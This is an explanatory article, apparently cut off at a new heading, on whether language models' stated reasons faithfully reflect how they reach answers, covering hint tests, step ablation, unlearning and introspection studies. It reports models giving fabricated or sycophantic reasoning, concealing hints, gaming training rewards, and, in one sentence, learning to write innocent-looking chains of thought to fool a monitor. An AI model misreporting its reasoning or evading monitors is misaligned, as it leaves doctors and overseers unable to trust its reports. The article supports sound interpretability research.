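# How far can large language models explain their decisions in medicine, aviation and cybersecurity?

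## What counts as an explanation of a language model's decision, and who needs one?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and the same model can then summarise a patient's record, sort security alerts or answer an engineer's question about a flight manual. If a doctor asks why it recommended a drug, it will also give a fluent explanation in medical terms. Explainability researchers study when such an explanation, or any other account of an AI system's output, accurately describes how the system produced that output.

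What counts as an explanation matters most where a mistake can injure someone and a named person has to sign for the decision, as in medicine, aviation and cybersecurity. Researchers have run direct experiments on language models' reasons in medicine and cybersecurity, but the evidence from aviation so far is mainly certification rules and work on other kinds of neural network.

### From prompt to answer

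Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses numbers called weights to compute new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer below. Training sets the weights, typically billions of them, and they stay fixed while people use the model.

Nearly all current language models share a design, the Transformer, whose characteristic step is attention: the numbers for one token take in information from other tokens. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. If a matrix $X$ holds the numbers for all the tokens, the layer multiplies it by three learned weight matrices to get queries $Q = XW^Q$, keys $K = XW^K$ and values $V = XW^V$, and then computes

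$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ scores tokens against one another. Dividing by the square root of $d_q$, the length of a query, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Each row of $Z$ is an average of the values, weighted accordingly, so the numbers computed at the end of a long prompt can depend heavily on the word "anaphylaxis" fifty lines earlier.

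After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It then adds that token to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one. With sampling, the same prompt can lead to a different answer on a second run. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the reasons can change too.

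A ward checklist might call for a scan when a patient shows two of five listed signs. Anyone can read the rule, apply it by hand and say which signs triggered the scan. A conventional program is longer, but a programmer can still find the line that produced the result. Nobody wrote the rule that a language model follows, and no single line of code accounts for its answer. The same weights help to produce answers about pneumonia and about poetry. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a computation spread over many components working at once, with several features sharing the same numbers. An engineer with full access could print every weight and activation behind one answer, but that complete record would be useless to a doctor.

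What people can hope for is an approximation. Atakishiyev and colleagues define a local explanation, meaning an explanation of one output, as a simpler function $g$ that behaves like the model $f$ for prompts close to the actual prompt $x$. The method looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}(f, g; \mathcal{N}_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how far $g$ strays from $f$ in the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_x$, $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily complexity counts. There is a price for readability here. A simpler $g$ is easier to follow and will usually match the model less well.

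### Three texts that pass for explanations

Most users read a self-explanation rather than a function $g$. A self-explanation is any account a model gives in words of why it produced its own answer. Three quite different kinds of text fit this definition, and they look much alike on a screen.

The chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Since every new token depends on the text so far, these steps can feed into the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps become material for further thought. The chain of thought is therefore a better candidate for an explanation than anything the model writes after its answer. But it shows only steps that could have shaped the answer, because the model's layers also carry information that never appears in the text. Yet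 Barez and colleagues, who used a language model to classify the claims in 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the chain being a true account of the internal computation. Of the 35 medical papers, whose classification they checked further, 14 did so.

Users of the leading commercial products usually see at most a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning and offers an optional summary, while Google describes its "thought summaries" as synthesised versions of the model's raw thoughts. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, no setting returns the original, and recent Claude models hide even the summary unless the developer turns it on. The summary may match the answer only loosely. In OpenAI's own example, the model is asked for the capital of France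 and answers in one plain sentence, but the summary dwells on whether to add a hint of the city's history and art. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026), a test on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, did not score such summaries because they were often empty and possibly unfaithful. A hospital that files one with a patient's notes has no record of the original chain of thought.

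An explanation requested after the answer is weaker still. When the user types "why?", the model computes a likely continuation of a text that now includes the question and the answer. The explanation cannot have helped to cause an answer that already existed, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the earlier computation. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the model has no separate information about how it made its prediction, and that the process that produced the answer runs again to produce the reasons. According to *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025), models tend to make up explanations when asked for the answer first and the explanation second.

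### Faithful, plausible, sound

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still uses the 2020 definition. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of confusing the two with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it. If the reasons are persuasive but played no part in the prediction, the judge may be worse off than if none had been given.

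They also describe an imaginary tool that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing and follow the model when they see them, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Better decisions therefore do not show that an explanation is faithful, and neither does a reader's approval. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly notes that an explanation can be persuasive whether or not the model is correct. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson where a doctor would spot the flaw.

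Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the model's computation leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead for ways to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough to use. Barez and colleagues give criteria that a shorter explanation should still meet. The stated steps must affect the answer, so that replacing one with its opposite would change it. The conclusion must come from those steps and not from an unstated motive, and the explanation must include every critical cause. They also list soundness, but concede that it is not a strict criterion because a model can itself reason badly. It is clearer to treat soundness separately, as the question of whether the stated reasoning is correct by the standards of the field.

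In an invented case, a 70-year-old woman has mild pneumonia. Her record documents a severe allergic reaction to penicillin, and a colleague's note ends "start doxycycline?" The model recommends doxycycline over amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. This choice is reasonable in every version of the case, but the versions differ in the reason the model displays and in what actually determined its answer.

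| | Stated reason: she is allergic to penicillin (sound) | Stated reason: penicillins do not work in people over 65 (unsound) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The allergy entry settled the answer | The false belief about age settled the answer |
| Unfaithful | The colleague's note settled the answer | The colleague's note settled the answer |

A competent doctor will catch the nonsense about age, whether or not the explanation is faithful. The two cases in the left-hand column are harder to tell apart because the doctor reads the same words in both. Someone would have to delete the colleague's note or the allergy entry and run the model again. The difference might show only with a later patient who is also allergic, but whose note ends "start amoxicillin?" A model that follows notes would then recommend the dangerous drug and could give a plausible reason for it.

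### Four users, four different needs

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists five purposes of explanations, including winning acceptance for a system, justifying a single decision, and exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it. A plausible explanation is enough to win acceptance, but exposing faulty reasoning requires a faithful explanation or some other way to find the error.

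A clinician checking one recommendation may want to see the evidence behind it, rather than an account of the model's workings or an argument for the recommendation. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following a Norwegian team that had built a system to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The developers expected to have to explain the model's inner workings. Asking clinicians what they wanted produced little, so the team showed them predictions without explanations and watched how they responded. When the system gave a 1% risk for a child who slightly worried the clinicians, one of them asked to see what the model had seen. The team then added a graph of predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video, which the clinicians used to find and replay the suspicious seconds. For one infant, the system predicted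 a 76% risk but the clinicians saw little cause for concern. They watched the video again, ran a further assessment and decided to follow the child more closely, although they still found no clear signs of the condition. The evidence comes from only three clinicians and nine infants, and the system analysed images rather than text. The study also recorded trust in the system without testing whether that trust was justified. Even so, a clinician using a language model has the same need for evidence to compare with an independent judgement, which in the pneumonia case means a link to the allergy entry.

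First-line analysts in a security operations centre decide whether to close or escalate each alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) puts the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real compromises. An explanation has no value to these analysts if it takes longer to check than the alert itself. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) identifies related obstacles, including explanations that appear outside the analysts' tools or do not use their concepts.

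For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security centre and built a language-model assistant that gathered evidence and drafted reports. Analysts would not accept its written statements of what the security databases had returned, even when the statements were correct. They used the assistant more after the researchers attached screenshots of the original pages, which a text-only model could not have invented. Only three tickets predate that change, so the comparison is suggestive at most. Across all 108 tickets, analysts kept at least some of the drafted text on 91% but agreed with the assistant's verdict on only 67%, often because they had context that it lacked. For example, it marked as uncertain 15 alerts about a kind of network tunnel that looks odd in isolation, but analysts closed them as harmless because students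 on that network routinely set up such tunnels. Quick checking is a safeguard only if people keep doing it, and over-reliance was a central concern among the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) describes patients as people who are affected by a system's decision but never use the system. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that designing explanations for clinicians can leave patients with little or no explanation. In the experiment behind *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers wrote explanations for a tool meant to reduce blindness, and only a few of the explanations addressed to patients covered what the result meant for them or what to do next. A patient who wants to contest a decision needs to know which facts counted, whether they were right, what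 would have changed the outcome, and who can reverse it. The explanation must also be faithful, because correcting a wrong entry in the record achieves nothing if the entry played no part in the decision, even if the explanation listed it as a reason.

An aviation certifier approves a design before it enters service, so there is no single decision to ask about. The certifier must judge how the system will behave in all the conditions it may operate in, including ones nobody has yet encountered. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) lists information on the steps developers took to verify and validate the system as a separate need of safety certifiers. Even a faithful explanation of one output would give the certifier little help, only slightly more than a merely persuasive one.

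The certifier seeks assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Explanations can be part of that evidence, alongside test results, design records and limits on what the system may do. The assurance gap is the difference between the evidence about a system that a rule requires or a responsible user needs and the evidence that current methods can supply. The size of the gap depends on who needs the evidence. An analyst who can open the original log may close most of it for one alert in a minute, even if the model's stated reasons are worth little. A patient whose letter gives a sound but unfaithful reason has no comparable check. A certifier could read many faithful explanations and still not know what the model will do with the next input.

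## Why can a model's stated reasons differ from what produced its answer?

A doctor cannot tell whether a model's stated reason is faithful by reading it, because that depends on whether the reason matches how the model computed its answer. The two can differ considerably even for a simple sum. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, as it added 36 and 59. The model used two methods at once. One estimated the total at about 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other determined that the last digit must be 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

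When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it gave the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct and overlaps with the traced routes in the last digit, but neither route carries a 1, and the explanation leaves out the rough estimate. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so a carrying step could exist somewhere the researchers did not see.

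### Parallel computation and spare routes

Barez and colleagues expect this kind of mismatch in any Transformer. They suggest that when a model is given 24 ÷ 3, different parts of the network may simultaneously retrieve a memorised fact, recognise the 8 times table and compute the division. Written explanations present steps in sequence, so a short one tends to describe one of these routes and omit the rest, including some that affected the answer. Most of the direct evidence comes from small models such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Barez and colleagues extend the point to larger models because they share the same architecture, which is reasonable but has not yet been demonstrated.

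When a model can reach the same answer by several routes, a step it states can describe something it really did and still be unnecessary. For example, a model asked for the square root of 144 might recall the answer, calculate it or match it to similar problems. It could then still answer 12 if "144 = 12 × 12" were deleted from its chain of thought. Researchers who disable one route sometimes find that another takes over, which they call the Hydra effect.

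Such a deletion is hard to interpret. In the pneumonia case, both the allergy entry and the colleague's note point to doxycycline. If either would have been enough for the model to choose it, deleting only one doesn't change the answer, and a tester who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. The tester would have to remove both to see that the model had relied on them.

### What training rewards

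Parallel computation makes a faithful account hard to write, but it does not explain why models give unfaithful ones so confidently. Anthropic points to training as the reason. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide, so it develops its own methods. When asked how it added 36 and 59, the model described the school method, which is what a person would most likely have written.

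Later training favours responses that people or automated graders rate highly. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that this process optimises models for coherent and helpful text, and that models also tend to agree with the user (sycophancy). A grader can judge whether an explanation is clear and medically correct, but does not see the activations behind the answer. Ordinary training does not compare the explanation with the model's computation, so a convincing false account of that computation is rewarded as much as a true one.

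Developers could add such a comparison, but the attempts that Barez and colleagues review had limited success. One group penalised inconsistencies during training and found that models often went back to plausible but unfaithful explanations on complex problems. Rewarding the appearance of good reasoning can also do harm. In another experiment, researchers gave models a higher reward when a monitor found nothing suspicious in the chain of thought. The models learned to write innocent-looking chains while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch.

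Sycophancy can also affect which false explanation a model gives. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the traced computation matched the written steps. For a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot easily compute, it wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. In a third version, the prompt included the user's own wrong answer, 4, and the model worked backwards from it. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gave 4 as the result.

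Two further checks support this reading. Suppressing the internal features for "4" or for division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new number. They could not trace why the model took up the suggestion, and they had built the example knowing what they hoped to find. Even so, this failure is more worrying than the one with the sum, where a person misled about the model's method still has the right total. Here the written steps looked like an independent check of the user's answer, but the model had derived them from that answer. A referring doctor's mistaken diagnosis could enter a prompt in the same way.

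### Four conditions, one of which does not belong

Barez and colleagues' criteria for a faithful chain of thought amount to four conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. The table applies them to the two traced cases and to the version of the pneumonia case in which a false belief about age determined the answer. The conditions can still be applied to the explanation in the addition case, even though it came after the answer.

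| Condition | Adding 36 and 59 | Cosine with a suggested answer | Pneumonia, with the false belief about age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance: changing a stated step would change the answer | Fails, because the answer already existed | Probably met, because the next step multiplies the written 0.8 | Met |
| Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning | Fails | Fails, because the suggestion fixed the conclusion in advance | Met |
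| Completeness: every critical cause appears | Fails, because the rough estimate is missing | Fails, because the true origin of 0.8 is missing | Met |
| Soundness: the reasoning is correct by the standards of the field | Met | Fails, because the cosine is invented | Fails |

The cosine column shows why a step's effect on the answer doesn't prove that the written reasoning is genuine. Changing the written 0.8 to 0.6 might well change the final answer to 3, even though the model chose 0.8 to reach an answer that was already fixed.

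The last column is a problem for soundness. Barez and colleagues do not treat soundness as a strict requirement, but a few lines later they contradict this by calling all four conditions jointly necessary. If soundness were necessary, a chain that openly stated the false belief about age would count as unfaithful, even though a developer would need that information to find the fault. They include soundness because people sometimes want models whose reasoning is both correct and readable. That is sensible to want, but it has no bearing on whether an explanation describes the model accurately.

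An error in a chain of reasoning can be a clue that the chain did not produce the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that gives the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 16, then adds the correct length, 13, to the other two sides, with no correction stated. This suggests that something outside the text supplied the 13. However, a chain with no errors can still be unfaithful, as the addition case shows.

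### When the written steps do real work

A model's chain of thought can be part of the computation that produces its answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute one after another before it must produce the next token. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model use it in further passes through the same layers. If a problem is hard enough, the model may be unable to reach the answer any other way. Barez and colleagues accept this and cite work in which chains of thought revealed that AI agents were earning rewards in training without doing the task properly. They conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

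This argument has two limits. Some models solve more problems when they can first produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, and models trained on corrupted reasoning steps can perform about as well as those trained on correct ones. Writing may therefore help partly through the extra computation and not through what the words say. Also, a stronger model may be able to answer at once a case that a weaker one has to work through in writing, and its written steps may then contribute nothing to the answer. A doctor can't easily tell whether a model relied on the content of its written steps for a particular patient.

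Another objection is that every explanation leaves things out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers often call a chain of thought unfaithful when it is only incomplete. They added a suggested answer, supposedly from a Stanford professor, to multiple-choice questions and collected chains of thought that never mentioned it. They then gave the model one of these chains with the original question, which did not include the suggestion. In the three small models they tested most fully, the suggested answer still became more probable. The chain had carried part of the suggestion's influence without mentioning it, so it was not simply made up after the model had chosen its answer.

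Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing cause does not make the rest of a chain false. But if the missing cause was decisive, the chain fails the completeness condition, and the practical danger is the same whether the chain is called false or incomplete. The danger may be even greater when the missing cause also shaped the stated steps. A reader would see what looks like a clinical argument for a drug, with no sign that a colleague's suggestion had influenced every step.

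Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that people also give reasons that did not cause their choices. Barez and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that demanding faithfulness therefore holds models to a higher standard. Institutions can check a professional's account against documents and licences, people do not normally undergo training that separates what they say from what they think, and researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. The first reply is weaker than the other two because it depends on the institution, and a hospital could check a model's statements against the record too. The third raises the question of whether a model can inspect its own internals.

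### Can a model observe its own computation?

Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that it cannot. Research from 2025 and 2026 has tested this by looking for privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example, since people know they are hungry without having to watch themselves eat. A correct self-report does not establish such access. One language model could correctly report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its sampling is, but later work showed that the clues were in the text it had just written, where any reader could use them.

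Comparisons between models give conflicting evidence on whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access, but that the ability does not carry over easily from one task to another.

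A more direct approach is to change a model's internal state and test whether it reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations for text that expressed a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted its activations for ordinary text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought, using a prompt that gave no clue to the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, reported the injection and correctly identified the concept about 20% of the time, and only when the injection had the right strength and was in the right layer. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that even successful reports may contain invented details.

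Models detect a change more easily than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in 54% of usable trials at its best layer, but named the right concept in no more than 14% at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is, much as people sometimes do when explaining their own behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this distinction with its finding that largely separate parts of the network handle detection and naming. It also suggests that models could perform better than they do now. When the researchers removed the internal signal behind refusals from one model, detection rose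 from 11% to 64% and false alarms from zero to 7%.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even detecting an injected concept amounts to self-observation. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt, rather than a direct change to the model's activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain the results just as well. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so the objection may not fully apply to those models.

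A clinician has little use for a report that something is unusual. The useful question is which facts counted and how heavily, and Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, come closest to asking it. They trained models to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden weights $p_i$ for five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine, and preferred the product $x$ with the higher score

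$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

where $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the ends of the range for attribute $i$. The training examples showed only the correct choices, never the weights. The researchers then worked out from the model's choices which weights it was actually using, and asked it in a separate conversation to state them. Because the weights were random, common sense could not supply the answer.

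Partway through training, the weights behind the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it stated. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Testing only its decisions would not have revealed how much more its explanations had improved. Atkinson and colleagues found that the learned preferences had moved to earlier layers, where they suspect the parts of the network that put information into words could use them. Across 32 other pairs of models, those that reported accurately used more similar internal components for choosing and reporting than those that did not.

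The experiment shows that models can avoid unfaithful self-explanation, at least for five numbers and a simple rule. It also shows that a model can make good decisions and still misstate its reasons. The smaller models learned to choose almost as well, but two of them ended up stating weights that tended to run opposite to the ones they used. All these models had special training on the task. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which trained models to report simpler internal signals, leaves open whether a model without such training has any privileged access to its own workings.

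## How is faithfulness measured, and what do the tests show?

Atkinson and colleagues could check what their model said about itself because they had set the correct weights and could infer the weights it used from its choices. Researchers don't have such a reference for ordinary questions, so they measure faithfulness indirectly. They change the prompt, the written reasoning, the model's weights or the facts of the case, and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Scores for one model, DeepSeek-R1, have ranged from 39% to 95%, so a percentage means little unless the test procedure is also given.

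### Planting a hint

A hint test plants a suggested answer in the prompt and checks whether the model's explanation mentions the suggestion when the model follows it. The method goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

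*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models trained to write long chains of thought. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Such training seems to help. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025, cited by Barez and colleagues) found that R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the training.

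In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using the six kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues had used. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then answered them again with hints that pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched from its first answer to the suggested one. This happened in 10,276 cases with the five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. It found an acknowledgement in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size barely predicted it.

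How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its stated source. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those attributed to a Stanford professor. When the prompt said that the model itself had given the answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was 35.5%. Of these sources, the professor is the closest to the colleague who wrote the note in the pneumonia case.

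Most users never see the reasoning chains that Young's judge read. A rougher check, which searched for words such as "professor", found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but in only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and in none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, although a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. When the hint is left out for either reason, a doctor who reads only the answer would not learn about it.

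All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which may make the models look more faithful than they are. Young describes an earlier experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a model advising a doctor will be least likely to mention a colleague's suggestion when the suggestion is right. The doctor would then have no warning that the model depends on such suggestions until one of them is wrong.

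Hint tests reveal only part of what a user needs to know. Barez and colleagues note that a low rate of reporting the hint is evidence of unfaithful explanations, but a high rate shows only that the model reported the hint. The other steps in its reasoning might still have had no effect on the answer. The test also works only when the hint changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that this happens less and less with capable models, leaving little to measure. They note that Anthropic said in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness. The open models in Young's study still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs on average, so the test can still be used on them.

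In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for faults in the chains that models write for ordinary problems, without planting hints. Barez and colleagues report that models in this study sometimes made a nonsensical leap in a hard competition problem and still gave the correct solution, without acknowledging the leap. This suggests that something outside the text produced the solution. But a stronger model that makes fewer visible errors would pass this check even if its chains were unfaithful.

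### The judge behind the percentage

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of hints in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests three reasons for the higher rate: the newer hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgements.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, isolated the effect of the judge by scoring the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the cases. When a panel of three language models also reviewed the cases that matched no pattern, the figure rose to 82.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, it was 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, the patterns and panel together gave 94.8%. The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the 12 models. Qwen3.5-27B came first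 with the panel and seventh with Claude.

The widest disagreement concerned the professor's opinion. The patterns and panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of these chains, but Claude found one in 53.9%. They gave the same verdict on 56.5% of the chains, which sounds respectable until one allows for chance. Two judges who said yes that often, but at random, would agree on about 53.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

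$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06$$

Perfect agreement would give 1, and agreement no better than chance would give 0.

The judges applied different criteria. A chain can mention the professor's view and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The text patterns count any mention, while Young asked Claude whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. A mention alone is still useful to a doctor because it shows that the model noticed the colleague's note. It can also mislead if the model presents the note as a minor point when the note determined the answer.

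The judges disagreed, and Young did not compare their verdicts with human labels, so the true rate is unknown. Zaman and Srivastava did compare the smaller model that judged their hint tests with human labels. The model matched the human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

### Removing the steps

Other researchers keep the question the same and alter the model's chain of thought. If removing a step doesn't change the answer, that step may have had no influence. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form of ablation with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers cut the chain short after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. They also inserted mistakes, reworded the text, or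 replaced all of it with dots.

In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's written working. Continuing from the altered line, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The inserted mistake changed its answer, so the model was using what it had written.

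How much the model used its chain varied greatly between tasks. On algebra problems like this one, having the chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. How much the chain improved accuracy partly explains the difference. It raised the model's score on the algebra from 28% to 43%, but on the easiest science questions the model scored 96% with or without it. However, on a set of logic questions, the chains strongly affected the answers while barely improving the score.

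Rewording the chains of thought barely changed accuracy, so their exact wording probably did not carry hidden useful information. Replacing the chains with dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly. Extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of the chains in this model, although some models can learn to use such filler.

Larger models depended less on their written steps. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing out its reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model often has the answer before it starts to write. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Step ablation can then test less of the reasoning,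 and an explanation the model writes afterwards needs a different test.

A step can also pass an ablation test without being genuine. The invented 0.8 in Anthropic's cosine problem would probably pass, because the next line of the working used it. Accurate reasoning can fail the test too. Lanham and colleagues stress that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still correctly describe how the model reached it.

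Tests that edit the chain have two further problems. First, Barez and colleagues warn that a chain with a missing or altered step may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model may react to the odd text rather than to the change in reasoning. Second, researchers often test only questions that the model answered correctly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which combines corrupted steps with measurements of the model's internal states, does this so that failures at the task do not distort the results. But this excludes wrong answers, for which a doctor or engineer most needs a faithful account.

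### Making the model forget

A model can still retrieve a fact such as "amoxicillin is a penicillin" from its weights after the sentence is deleted from its chain of thought. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the weights. For each sentence in a chain, they adjusted a copy of the model to make that sentence less probable, then asked the copy the original question without a chain of thought. They counted the chain as faithful if this changed the answer for at least one sentence.

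Across four small models and four sets of questions, between 22% and 71% of the chains passed the unlearning test. The researchers also ran Lanham and colleagues' test with inserted mistakes on the same models and questions. The unlearning test identified more chains as faithful in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, which suggests that editing only the text can miss steps that matter. In one of the other four, only 22% of chains passed the unlearning test, while 50% passed the mistake test.

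Tutek and colleagues treat their figure as a minimum. A chain might fail because the unlearning did not work or the model had another route to the same answer, rather than because the chain was unfaithful. But chains can also pass by accident. In most of the experiments, unlearning one sentence also changed between 1% and 5% of the answers to other questions in the same set, though some of those questions may have needed the forgotten fact. One changed answer is enough for a pass, so the risk of an accidental pass grows with the number of sentences. If each sentence carried an independent 3% risk, a chain of five sentences would pass by accident about 14% of the time ($1 - 0.97^5 \approx 0.14$).

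The researchers also asked people to rate how strongly each sentence supported the model's answer. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of making the model forget the sentence, so readers could not identify the important steps by judging which ones sounded relevant. Making a model forget a sentence requires access to its weights, so a hospital that rents a commercial model cannot run this test.

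### Predicting the model's next answer

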